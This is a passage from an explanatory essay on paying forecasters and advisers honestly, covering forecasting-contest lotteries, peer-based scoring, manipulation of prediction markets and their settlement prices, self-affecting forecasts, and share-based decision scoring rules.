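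Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a more crowded contest using the scoring rule of the forecasting site Metaculus. One forecaster knew the exact distribution of every answer and faced 30 others over five questions. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when reporting honestly, compared with about 9.7% for an entrant drawn at random. Distorting one answer raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions, distorting a single answer helped much less.

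### Averaging exaggerated forecasts

Exaggeration can help a principal who averages the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer that models forecasters who have some information in common and some of their own. In this model, a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones.

Exaggerated forecasts can make a simple average more accurate, because simple averages are often too cautious. Suppose three people start from a probability of 0.5, and each then sees a separate clue that is right 70% of the time. If all three clues favour the event, each person forecasts 0.7, and the average is also 0.7. Someone who saw all three clues would multiply the odds together, (7/3)³, and arrive at about 0.93. If each person had exaggerated to 0.9, the average would have been much closer to 0.93.

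Witkowski and colleagues reply that a principal with honest forecasts can make this correction itself. Methods that push the average away from one half consistently beat simple averaging in practice. The principal can also choose how far to push, whereas in a contest the size of the exaggeration depends on the prizes and on what entrants expect the others to do. The 2013 result is therefore a better argument against simple averages than for contests that reward gaming.

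### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest, in which the reports and outcomes alone decide the winner, can be strictly incentive compatible. Replacing the Brier score with another formula would therefore not keep forecasters honest in the standard contest.

To see why, consider a single event with the rivals' reports held fixed. Each possible report either always wins, wins only if the event happens, wins only if it doesn't, or never wins. Among any five different reports, at least two must therefore win in exactly the same circumstances, and a forecaster who believes one of those two probabilities has the same chance of winning if they report the other. With m events there are 2^m possible sets of outcomes and 2^(2^m) possible patterns of winning and losing. Because that number is finite and the number of possible reports is infinite,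 some different reports must still share a pattern.

The way out is to let chances of winning vary smoothly with scores. Witkowski and colleagues' *Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism*, or ELF, reuses the formula for dividing a fixed sum, which gives everyone an equal share and then adjusts it for their score minus the others' average. Each share becomes a probability of winning the whole prize. For three forecasters who report 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the chances are:

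| Report | Chance if the event happens | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40.5% | 17.2% |
| 0.7 | 36.5% | 33.2% |
| 0.4 | 23.0% | 49.7% |

A forecaster's chance of winning now rises linearly with their own score, so reporting honestly is best whatever the others do. This is true even for forecasters who dislike risk, as it is whenever the payment is a chance of winning a fixed prize. In the earlier example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 0.8 and a 48.5% chance by reporting 1.

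The gap between those two figures is small because ELF rewards accuracy only slightly, which is its weakness. For several events, ELF averages each forecaster's chances of winning across all of them and draws one winner, which is equivalent to picking one event at random and running the lottery on that event alone. This keeps forecasters honest even if the events are related, but the formula still caps each forecaster's chance at 2/n. In a contest with 100 entrants, a perfect forecaster therefore wins at most 2% of the time, however many questions there are.

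A second version, I-ELF, adds up many lotteries instead:

1. For each event, the organiser calculates every forecaster's chance with the ELF formula.
2. The organiser draws one forecaster with those chances and awards them a point.
3. After all the events, the forecaster with the most points wins the prize, and the organiser breaks any tie at random.

Better forecasters collect points faster, so the best one's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of independent events grows. Honesty remains the best strategy as long as forecasters think they can learn nothing about one event from the outcome of another or the reports on it. They can then treat each event separately, and a better chance of each point means a better chance of the prize. The organiser should draw the points only after all the forecasts are in, because a forecaster who knew the running totals might misreport to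 improve their chance of winning.

When events are related, a point may be more likely to decide the contest in some circumstances than in others, and forecasters can gain by shifting their reports towards those circumstances. An election contest with a question for every state would have this problem, because one polling error can affect many states. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) notes that I-ELF's guarantee does not cover such cases. Where the guarantee holds, *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) extends it to a principal who chooses a forecaster each round based on past results.

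### How many questions an honest contest needs

I-ELF's lotteries add a lot of luck, which takes many questions to average out. Frongillo and colleagues illustrate this with one perfect forecaster competing against others who are wrong about everything. With 100 entrants, the perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning the point for each question, and every other entrant has just under a 1% chance. After 100 questions, the perfect forecaster has about two points on average, but at least one of the others will usually have four or more.

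They propose a compromise based on *multiplicative weights*, a method from machine learning. The organiser still draws the winner at random, but only once, with chances proportional to

e^(η × total score),

where η is a small positive number that the organiser chooses. One question can change a forecaster's total by at most 1. If η is small, the chance of winning is almost a straight line over that range, so the forecaster has little to gain by misreporting. Frongillo and colleagues prove that any report more than 4η away from the forecaster's belief is worse than some other available report, whatever the rivals do. With η = 0.0025, forecasters should stay within one percentage point of what they believe. But a lead of 100 points then makes someone only about 1.28 times as likely to win as the person behind, so this contest needs many questions too.

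Frongillo and colleagues measure accuracy as 1 minus the average squared distance between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities. Their formulas give the number of questions that is enough to pick someone within 0.1 of the most accurate entrant, at least 95% of the time:

| Contest | Honesty | Questions for 100 entrants | Questions for 1,000 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | assumed | 1,500 | 2,000 |
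| Multiplicative weights | within 0.01 of belief | 166,000 | 212,000 |
| I-ELF | exact | 444,000 | 5.6 million |

The proofs show that these numbers are sufficient, but fewer questions may be enough, so the growth with the number of entrants is more informative. For the standard contest and multiplicative weights, the number of questions required rises only with the logarithm of the number of entrants. For I-ELF, it rises slightly faster than the number of entrants, and Frongillo and colleagues prove that no better analysis could remove this. They conclude that strategic behaviour need not raise the number of questions by more than a constant factor, though that factor is about 100 in their formulas.

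The 2017 Kaggle contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no questions. The formula for the standard contest requires about 1,800 questions, and the one for I-ELF requires 2.3 million. Even with that many questions, the guarantee is loose, because a forecaster who misses the true probability by 0.3 on every question still counts as within 0.1 of a perfect one. Tightening the margin to 0.01 would multiply the required number of questions by 100.

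### Scoring against the most accurate peers

In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no significant contest that has used either kind of lottery, and they think organisers dislike picking winners at random. They propose a deterministic alternative, starting from the idea that the standard contest is already a kind of lottery because a single outcome is weak evidence of the true probability. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who reported 6% gets a terrible score even though the forecast was excellent.

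WOMAC, short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd", replaces the outcome with an estimate of what a good forecast would have been. To score one forecaster on one question, the organiser

1. sets aside that forecaster's reports and that question's outcome,
2. uses the remaining questions to find the combination of the other forecasters that best predicted the outcomes,
3. applies the same combination to their reports on the question, and
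4. scores the forecaster by the squared distance from the result.

The forecaster with the smallest total distance wins. In practice, Srinivasan and colleagues use a simple average of the forecasts of the most accurate peers. Averaging roughly the top 5% fitted the outcomes best.

They tested whether WOMAC scores pick out skill better than ordinary Brier scores, using two sets of past forecasts. One came from a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, with 50 questions and 1,683 people who had answered all of them. The other came from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a US intelligence research programme, with 58 questions and 304 people who had answered enough of them to be included. They scored everyone on 5 to 40 questions and checked how well the scores predicted accuracy on ten others, repeating this with 150 random samples for each number of questions. WOMAC scores predicted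 accuracy better than ordinary scores in both sets, though the improvement was smaller in the second. The results changed little with the number of top peers they averaged, or when the contest had 100 entrants instead of all 1,683.

This is good evidence that WOMAC would waste fewer questions than the standard contest. It doesn't show whether WOMAC keeps forecasters honest, because the forecasters in both sets did not know that anyone would score them this way.

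The argument for honesty relies on a theorem about an ideal contest, in which the organiser knows the true probabilities and scores everyone against them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, provided that questions are independent, forecasters' errors are independent and symmetric around the truth, and small errors are more likely than large ones. This means that honesty is a forecaster's best strategy if everyone else is honest, which is a weaker guarantee than ELF's. They also prove that scoring against a less noisy estimate of the truth makes the best forecaster more likely to win. They do not prove that honesty is an equilibrium under WOMAC itself, and say that its complexity makes the incentives hard to analyse directly.

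The gap matters because WOMAC pays people to be close to their best peers. A forecaster who has learned something those peers have not might believe the probability is 0.9 but expect their average to be 0.4. If the average is 0.4, an honest report would incur a penalty of 0.25 in squared distance, and a report of 0.4 would incur none, whether or not the event happens. Srinivasan and colleagues answer that WOMAC selects peers for their accuracy against real outcomes, which peer-scoring schemes cannot do when no outcome exists. That should reassure forecasters who expect the peers' average to match their own belief, but it does not help those with unusual information, whose reports the principal may need most.

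### Faults in real platforms

Sempere and Lawsen examined the rules that several forecasting sites used in 2021. Some of the problems they found would arise even if every forecaster reported honestly, because the rules also affected which questions people answered.

A site that ranks people by their average Brier score gives them a reason to avoid hard questions. On a scale where higher is better, someone with an average of 0.84 can expect to lower it by answering any question with a true probability between 0.2 and 0.8, even if they know that probability exactly. A site that ranks people by total points gives them a reason to answer questions even when they have nothing to add. Sempere and Lawsen thought that a newcomer to Metaculus could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median forecast on every question. At least one of the top ten forecasters there was less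 accurate per question than the community forecast. Copying also makes the community forecast slower to respond to news, because people who copy seldom return to update.

The most serious fault was in the score used by Good Judgment Open, a public site from which the superforecasting company Good Judgment recruits, and by CSET-Foretell, which ran on the same software. These sites averaged a forecaster's Brier scores over the days a question was open, and a question closed early if the event happened. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise will not happen at all, but the question stays open for a year. If the event happens, the forecast from those two weeks makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, the same forecast counts for only 2 weeks out of 52. The best opening report is therefore

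0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 0.74.

Under this rule, someone who believes the probability is 10% should report 74%. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's forecasts started too high, as the rule would encourage. They doubt that anyone inflated their forecasts deliberately, since people can learn what a scoring rule rewards without working out why.

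Forecasters who compete also have a reason to keep what they know to themselves. Sempere and Lawsen found that Metaculus's ten highest-ranked forecasters had commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they forecast, with a median of 9%. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that it was better not to share. The organisers of a tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize fund began requiring at least three comments from each participant, but could not make anyone include their best insights.

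Forecasters can also gain by misleading their rivals. In 2017 an unknown polling firm, Delphi Analytica, published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Michigan's sitting senator. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on the senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. The political scientist Michael McDonald suspected that the people behind the poll mainly wanted to fool the press, but also wanted to move the market. In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen did not think false information was an urgent problem for forecasting contests, though they expected larger prizes to make it worse.

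A lottery that rewards honest forecasts still gives entrants a reason to withhold information from each other. In an ELF contest with 100 entrants, someone who shares an insight that raises everyone else's score by 0.1 lowers their own chance of winning from about 1% to about 0.9%. A principal who wants forecasters to help each other can instead pay each one according to their own proper score, so that a rival's improvement doesn't reduce their payment.

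## Forecasters who can influence the event they are paid on

Even without rivals, the guarantee of honesty fails if forecasters can affect the events they predict. On October 30, 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by listing "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) explained that the words came from an $84,000 market on the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket, where people had bet on what Coinbase would say during the call. By saying the words, Armstrong decided bets that other people had made. According to DL News, he told his listeners that tracking the market had distracted him.

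A forecaster can influence the result of a bet by acting on the event (as Armstrong did), by altering the measurement that settles it, or by publishing a forecast that changes what other people do.

### Acting on the event

The Brier score rewards forecasters for making events predictable. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.75 on a fifty-fifty event and 1 on a certain one, so someone who can decide a fifty-fifty event raises their expected score by 0.25 by doing so, whichever outcome they choose.

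A market scoring rule also pays more for correctly predicting an unexpected outcome. If the last forecast was 0.9, a trader who reports 1 and makes the event happen gains 0.01, while one who reports 0 and prevents it gains 0.81. If everyone expects a project to finish on time, an employee who can delay it would earn far more by betting on a delay and causing one than by helping the project finish on time.

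*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models a market in which the two traders, Alice and Bob, also decide the outcome. Each has a private clue, either 0 or 1. The market opens at 0.5, Alice trades first, and Bob may or may not trade after her. Then each votes 0 or 1, and the contract settles at the average of the two votes. If Bob has not traded, he votes the same as his clue.

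With the Brier score, the game is easiest to solve backwards. Once Alice has raised the price above 0.5, she earns more from a higher average, so she votes 1. If Bob trades, he knows this, so he knows the average will be 1 if he votes 1 and 0.5 if he votes 0. He can move the price to that average and earn the square of the distance he moves it. From a price of 0.6, he gains 0.16 by voting 1 and only 0.01 by voting 0. From a price of 0.9, these gains are reversed. He therefore votes 1 if the price is below 0.75 and 0 if it is above.

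If Alice is sure that Bob will trade, she therefore moves the price to 0.75 and stops. Bob moves it to 1, and both vote 1. Without needing to discuss it, they collect the largest payment the market can make, with 0.1875 going to Alice and 0.0625 to Bob. (Alice can equally move the price down to 0.25, and then both vote 0.) The market's record looks perfect because the closing price matches the average vote. But Bob ignored his clue when he voted, and Alice's price revealed only which clue she thought Bob was more likely to have.

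If Bob never trades, Alice does best by reporting the average vote she expects. Suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that his clue is 1. She votes 1 herself, expects an average of 0.875, and moves the price there. But she reports this honest price only if Bob is very unlikely to trade. Chakraborty and Das find that a chance of about 4.6% is enough to make her choose 0.75 instead. If Bob doesn't trade, she earns 0.141 at a price of 0.875, only slightly more than the 0.125 she would expect at 0.75. If he trades, he votes against her at 0.875 and she loses 0.141, whereas at 0.75 she would gain 0.188.

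In the model in *Trading on a Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016), prices are informative when some of the people who decide the outcome are unlikely to trade, and traders collude when all of them are likely to. Each trader in the model controls half the outcome, which is a worst case, so the model fits a small committee better than a national election. A principal can help keep prices informative by barring the people who decide the outcome from trading, but those people often know the most about it.

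### Moving the price that settles the contract

Few traders can control the price of Bitcoin for long, but some bets depend on its price at a single moment. On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start, and nothing otherwise. At first, Polymarket took both prices from single readings of a feed that combines prices from many exchanges. Someone who held the contract could buy Bitcoin just before the window closed to push up the final reading and collect the $1.

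Dai, Jia and Yu (*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, first posted June 2026) looked for these pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. They compared trading there from July to early October 2025, before Polymarket offered any contracts of this type, with trading in the eight weeks after the launch. In the final ten seconds of each window, the typical gap between buying and selling grew by about 50% relative to the rest of the window. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows where the contract was still close to even odds and a push was most likely to decide it. Part of the final price movement then reversed within ten seconds, which doesn't usually happen when real news moves a price. About a quarter of the movement reversed in the close windows and a tenth in the others.

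In a typical window, people trade far less on Polymarket (about 105,000 one-dollar contracts) than on Binance ($3.15 million of Bitcoin). But a manipulator only needs to outweigh other traders for the last few seconds, and in half of all windows Bitcoin's price changes by less than 0.07%.

Dai and colleagues flagged the tenth of windows in which late trading was most lopsided compared with earlier trading in the same window. When the market gave one side at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the close, that side lost 34% of the time if the lopsided late trading went against it, and 1% of the time in ordinary windows. Some of this difference would appear without manipulation, because a sudden price change that makes a favourite lose usually comes with heavy trading in the same direction. Hedging is a less likely explanation, because the value of an almost decided contract barely responds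 to Bitcoin's price, so a dealer who has sold the contract has little risk to offset by buying Bitcoin.

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, which let Dai and colleagues calculate the profit of every account:

| Group | Accounts | Flagged windows | Other windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected manipulators | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
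| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

Market makers are dealers who offer to buy and sell throughout the window, and they tend to withdraw their offers near the end when the result is close. Ordinary traders bear most of the losses. Dai and colleagues identified the suspected manipulators by their profits, choosing accounts that traded in at least five flagged windows and made at least $2,000 in them. That rule will include some traders who were only lucky and leave more of the losers in the other groups, so the table probably overstates how much money manipulators took.

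The best evidence comes from a change Polymarket made after the study's first version appeared. Since August 14, 2026, it has settled the five-minute contract on an average price over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moves the result only a sixth as much. The late jump in trading shrank to 13%, the extra price movement disappeared, and lopsided late trading no longer made an upset by the side it favoured more likely. Dai and colleagues' profit rule picked out 921 accounts in the 79 days before the change. Those accounts made $7.4 million in flagged windows during that period and $8,000 in the 79 days from August 14, though part of that drop may be lucky streaks ending.

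A longer window also helps prevent manipulation. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same price feed and attracted plenty of money, but late trading on Binance rose only about 7% when it settled, and prices did not reverse afterwards. Over fifteen minutes, Bitcoin's price has usually moved too far from where it started for one burst of trading to decide the bet.

### Pushing a forecast without changing the outcome

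Some people care more about moving a forecast than about winning their bets. A campaign, for example, may want its candidate to look like a likely winner. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* considers traders with a stake in a decision that the forecast will inform. These traders don't influence the event or its measurement, and they expect to lose money on their bets. But a small push costs them little. Under the Brier score, a trader who believes the probability is 0.50 and moves the price to 0.55 expects to lose 0.0025, or 1% of the most the market could pay out.

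Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long a bet made to move a market's price keeps affecting it. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. For each market, they chose at random, with equal probability, whether to bet enough to raise the price by 5 percentage points, bet enough to lower it by 5 points, or do nothing. Because the choice was random, any lasting difference between the three groups of markets must come from the bets or from chance.

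| Time after the bets | Average gap between raised and lowered prices |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half the effect remained after two months, whereas much of the earlier research had found that other traders quickly undo a push. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their pushes lasted because they were small enough to look plausible, and because traders who see a new price may take it as information. Consistent with that explanation, prices closed 47% of the gap in a week when the same question was also on Metaculus, where traders could find a second opinion, compared with 23% for other questions. The gap also closed faster in markets with more traders.

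The markets were small, averaging 27 traders, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. They later repeated the experiment with 4-point pushes in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, spending about $16 on each. The gap shrank, but the raised prices stayed above the lowered ones on each of the six days for which they had complete data.

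No similar experiment exists on the largest markets, where moving the price costs much more. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market with one or more very rich, biased traders. These traders could move the price temporarily, and they moved it further when they held a larger share of the money or were more biased. The effect lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to learn from new information.

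### Forecasts that change what people do

A forecast can change an event even if nobody intends it to. A newspaper that predicts a run on a bank gives readers a reason to withdraw their money. Suppose the paper pays its forecaster by Brier score, and that publishing a forecast of r makes the probability of a run 0.16 + 0.2r. Only one forecast is then *self-consistent*, meaning that it equals the probability of the event once people have read it. That forecast is 0.2, because 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2. But it doesn't earn the most:

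| Published forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.16 | 0.840 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.846 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.840 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.822 |

A report normally can't change p(1 − p), the uncertainty term in the expected Brier score, but here it can. Publishing 0.1 when the resulting probability is 0.18 adds 0.0064 to the expected score for inaccuracy. But it also makes a run less likely and the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the uncertainty term by 0.0124.

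In this case the forecaster's dishonesty makes the bank safer, but at a bank in more trouble the same incentive makes a run more likely. If the probability of a run is 0.64 + 0.2r, the self-consistent forecast is 0.8, but the forecaster earns most by publishing 0.9, which raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.82.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study this problem both for human experts and for AI systems that people would use only to make predictions. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the only forecast that matches the probability it leads to does not have the highest expected score. For the Brier score, the size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the event. In the examples above, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2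 percentage points to the probability, and the best report misses the resulting probability by 0.2 times the report's distance from one half, or 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If each extra percentage point adds more than half a percentage point, the best report is always 0 or 1.

Even a rule that made forecasters give self-consistent forecasts could leave them with more than one to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which a forecast of a 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 probability of a run would make that probability correct. Under the Brier score, 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected score of 0.91, so the forecaster has no financial reason to prefer a calm week to a likely run.

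For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design a rule that keeps the error as small as the principal likes, if the principal knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But the stakes then have to vary enormously with the probability. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake on accuracy near a probability of two thirds, and only a few cents near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error as small as the principal likes.

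It may be easier to change who makes the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues find that a market's price ends up close to self-consistent if each trader has only a small influence on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes having forecasters compete for payments that sum to zero, as under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule. This can work in the bank example. Suppose the newspaper publishes the average of two forecasts and pays each forecaster their own score minus the other's. Making the run easier to predict then helps both equally, so the uncertainty term cancels and only accuracy counts. If one reports 0.2, the other does best by also reporting 0.2.

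### Forecasting one's own work

Sometimes the principal wants the forecaster to influence the event. For example, an employer who asks the programmer building a feature to estimate when it will be ready wants both an accurate estimate and a quick finish. Paying by Brier score alone can discourage a quick finish. A programmer who has reported a 0.3 chance of finishing on time earns 0.91 by finishing late and only 0.51 by finishing on time.

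A fixed bonus for finishing on time can solve this. Armantier and Treich's result on side payments implies that the bonus doesn't change a risk-neutral forecaster's best report. With a bonus of 1, this programmer earns 1.51 for finishing on time and 0.91 for finishing late. This is the smallest bonus that ensures finishing late never pays more, whatever the programmer reported.

*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) applies the same idea to forecasts of how long a task will take. A worker tells a manager what they know about the task, the manager forecasts how long it will take, and the worker then does it. The worker can choose to work below full speed. The company wants the worker to share information and work at full speed, and the manager to forecast honestly. It also wants the two of them to have nothing to gain by colluding.

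Bacon and colleagues show how a sensible-looking scheme fails. Suppose the company pays the manager for accuracy and pays the worker twice the forecast minus the time taken. This rewards the worker for finishing quickly, but also for hiding any information that would shorten the forecast. The two can also collude. If they forecast 20 days for a ten-day job and the worker takes all 20, the manager gets a perfect score and the worker's pay rises from 10 to 20.

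They then describe all the smooth rules that meet the company's aims in their model. One of the simplest, for a task that can't take more than 20 days, pays both the manager and the worker

(20 − time taken)² − (forecast − time taken)².

The first part rewards speed and the second penalises inaccuracy. With a forecast of ten days, the payments are:

| Days taken | Accuracy penalty alone | Combined rule |
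|---|---|---|
| 8 | −4 | 140 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 12 | −4 | 60 |

With only the accuracy penalty, a worker who could finish in eight days would earn more by waiting until the tenth. Under the combined rule, each day saved is worth 20. The forecast doesn't affect the speed reward, so the best forecast is still the average time the manager expects. If the task is equally likely to take 8 or 12 days, a forecast of 10 earns 100 on average and a forecast of 12 earns 96. Padding the schedule no longer helps either, because if the pair forecast 15 days and took 15, each would earn only 25. The worker's pay also depends on the forecast's accuracy, so the worker has a reason to tell the manager everything they know.

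The rule assumes that the worker doesn't mind working at full speed or already has another reason to. If effort is unpleasant, the payment for each day saved has to be large enough to make up for it. That payment falls as the forecast gets longer, from 20 a day with a forecast of ten days to 4 a day with a forecast of 18, so the incentive is weakest on the slowest tasks. Bacon and colleagues also assume that a worker can't report an unfinished task as finished. A company that can't tell careful work from rushed work would pay extra for the rushed work.

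## An adviser paid in shares of the project

An adviser who does none of the work on a project can still determine how it turns out, because the principal may follow the adviser's recommendations. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study a firm that must choose one of several options and hires an expert who knows more about them than it does. The expert recommends an option and forecasts its result. The firm takes that option, observes the result, and pays the expert according to a formula called a *decision scoring rule*. The payment can depend on the forecast and the result, but not on how the other options would have turned out, because nobody learns that.

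Rewarding good advice would be easy if the client could always find out what a recommendation would have earned, even without following it. Share prices are public, for example, so a client can check how an adviser's tip performed without having bought the shares. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score for such cases that pays the adviser whatever the recommendation would have been worth, whether or not the client followed it. But a company that builds one of two possible factories never finds out what the other would have earned.

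### Why paying for accuracy fails

Suppose the firm is choosing between two products. The first is equally likely to earn $0, $2 million, $4 million or $10 million, for an average of $4 million. The second is certain to lose $1 million. The firm pays the expert by the version of the Brier score for more than two outcomes, which is twice the probability the expert gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast.

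An honest forecast for the first product earns 2 × 1/4 − 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, whichever outcome occurs. An honest forecast for the second earns 2 − 1 = 1. The expert therefore earns four times as much by recommending the product that loses money. The forecast that comes with this bad advice is honest, so the firm would find nothing wrong with it afterwards.

The same thing happens when a project can only succeed or fail. Under the simpler Brier score used earlier, an expert who forecasts honestly expects a score of 0.75 from a project with an even chance of success and 0.91 from one with a 10% chance, and so prefers the project that is more likely to fail. Othman and Sandholm, who pointed out the problem in 2010, proved that no rule that treats success and failure symmetrically can avoid it.

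An expert who receives a share of the profit and a smaller payment for accuracy can still recommend the less profitable product. Suppose the firm pays 1% of the profit plus $20,000 times the Brier score. The risky first product is then worth $40,000 + $5,000 = $45,000 to the expert. A safe product certain to earn $3 million is worth $30,000 + $20,000 = $50,000, so the expert recommends it, and the firm gives up $1 million in expected profit. A smaller payment for accuracy reduces the possible loss but doesn't eliminate it. Even at $2,000 times the score, the expert would choose the safe product if it earned up to $150,000 less than the first product's expected profit.

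### What an honest rule can reward

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this limit applies to every formula that never gives the expert a reason to recommend a worse option. Such a formula can strictly reward the expert only for recommending the best option and for honestly stating that option's expected value to the firm. It cannot also strictly reward an honest account of the risks. The proof leaves aside some extreme cases, such as an option certain to produce the best possible result, and goes roughly as follows.

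Suppose two options have the same expected value, but one is safe and the other is risky. If an honest expert earned more by recommending the safe one, the expert would still recommend a safe option that was slightly worse than the risky one. To prevent this, the rule must pay the same on average for any two options with the same expected value.

Now suppose the expert believes a project will earn either $0 or $10 million, with equal probability, but reports a 25% chance of each and a 50% chance of $5 million. This false forecast has the right average but the wrong spread. It is an even mixture of the true forecast and a forecast of a certain $5 million. All three forecasts have an average of $5 million, so each must earn the same expected payment, V, when the expert believes it and reports it. The false report would therefore earn an expected V if it were true. This V is the average of the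 report's expected payment when the project is an even gamble between $0 and $10 million and its expected payment when the project is certain to make $5 million. Neither can exceed V, because honesty is always a best strategy, so both must equal V, and the expert loses nothing by misdescribing the risk.

The payment must also rise in a straight line with the result. If it curved upwards, an expert would earn more from a risky option than from a safe one with the same average, and if it curved downwards, less. Finally, the line can never slope down, or the expert would look for the worst option. So whatever the expert reports, the payment takes the form

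payment = (number of shares) × result + fixed amount,

where the number of shares is never negative. A share here pays $1 for each unit of value the firm gets from the project. The report can change the number of shares and the fixed amount, but nothing else.

This is a serious limit for a firm that wants to know the risks as well as the best option. For example, it may need to know the chance of a loss large enough to bankrupt it, but Oesterheld and Conitzer show that it cannot pay its adviser to reveal that chance without also distorting the advice. The firm can count the harm of bankruptcy in the value of the result, so that a loss of $10 million subtracts more than a gain of $10 million adds. The adviser will then consider the danger when choosing an option, but will still have no financial reason to describe it correctly.

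The limit disappears when a project can only succeed or fail, because the expected value then reveals the probability of success. A firm can also pay for accuracy about facts that the advice doesn't change. For example, if it plans to survey customers before choosing, it can use the Brier score to pay the expert for predicting the survey's result, and pay for the recommendation in shares.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a scoring rule can lead an adviser to recommend the principal's favourite option if and only if a convex function can represent the principal's preferences over probability distributions. A principal who wants the highest expected value meets this condition. So does the unusual principal who simply likes predictable results, for whom the Brier score would be a good way to pay for advice. A principal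 who would rather toss a coin between two options than take either of them, perhaps for fairness, does not meet this condition.

### Selling shares at a rising price

A fixed share of the profit, such as 1%, is enough to make the expert recommend the best option. But it doesn't reward an honest estimate of the option's value, because the expert receives 1% whatever the estimate. To get an honest estimate as well, Oesterheld and Conitzer have the firm offer shares at a price that rises with the number bought. An expert who thinks each share is worth 0.6 will keep buying until the next one costs 0.6, so the number bought reveals the estimate.

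In the simplest version, the firm measures results on a scale from 0 to 1, and the price of the next share equals the number already bought. An expert who reports r buys r shares for a total of r²/2 and is paid

score = r × result − r²/2.

If the recommended option has a true expected value of 0.6, three possible reports compare as follows:

| Report | Shares bought | Total price | Expected value of the shares | Expected score |
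|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

An expert who reports 0.8 buys the last 0.2 shares at prices between 0.6 and 0.8, although each is worth only 0.6. One who reports 0.4 passes up shares that cost less than they are worth. In general, the expected score is m²/2 − (r − m)²/2, where r is the report and m is the option's true expected value. The second term penalizes a wrong estimate, as the Brier score does. The first term rises with m, so the expert also wants to recommend the best option. For an option with an expected value of 0.5, the expected score is at most 0.125.

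The share rule corresponds to the tangents to a convex curve described earlier, with the slope as the number of shares. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, show that the same construction covers many problems besides forecasting, including auctions. Oesterheld and Conitzer use that result and add the condition that the curve must never slope down as the option gets better. The Brier curve slopes down when the chance of success is below one half, which is why the Brier score rewards recommending hopeless projects.

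The expert can lose money. After reporting 0.6, the expert loses 0.18 if the project fails completely and earns 0.42 if it succeeds completely. Adding a fixed payment of 0.5 keeps the total between 0 and 1, and the firm can then scale all the payments to what it can afford. An expert who dislikes risk would buy too few shares and might recommend a safe option over a better one, unless the firm pays with a chance of winning a fixed prize.

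Shares also do not cancel out an expert's private reasons for preferring one option. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) analyses scoring rules for experts who have such reasons.

### Advice from several experts

Hanson's method of paying each person for improving on the last forecast fails with shares. Suppose the first expert recommends a project and reports a value of 0.8, and a second expert believes the best available option is worth only 0.5. If the firm pays the second expert the difference between their scores, the payment is

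(0.5 × result − 0.125) − (0.8 × result − 0.32) = 0.195 − 0.3 × result.

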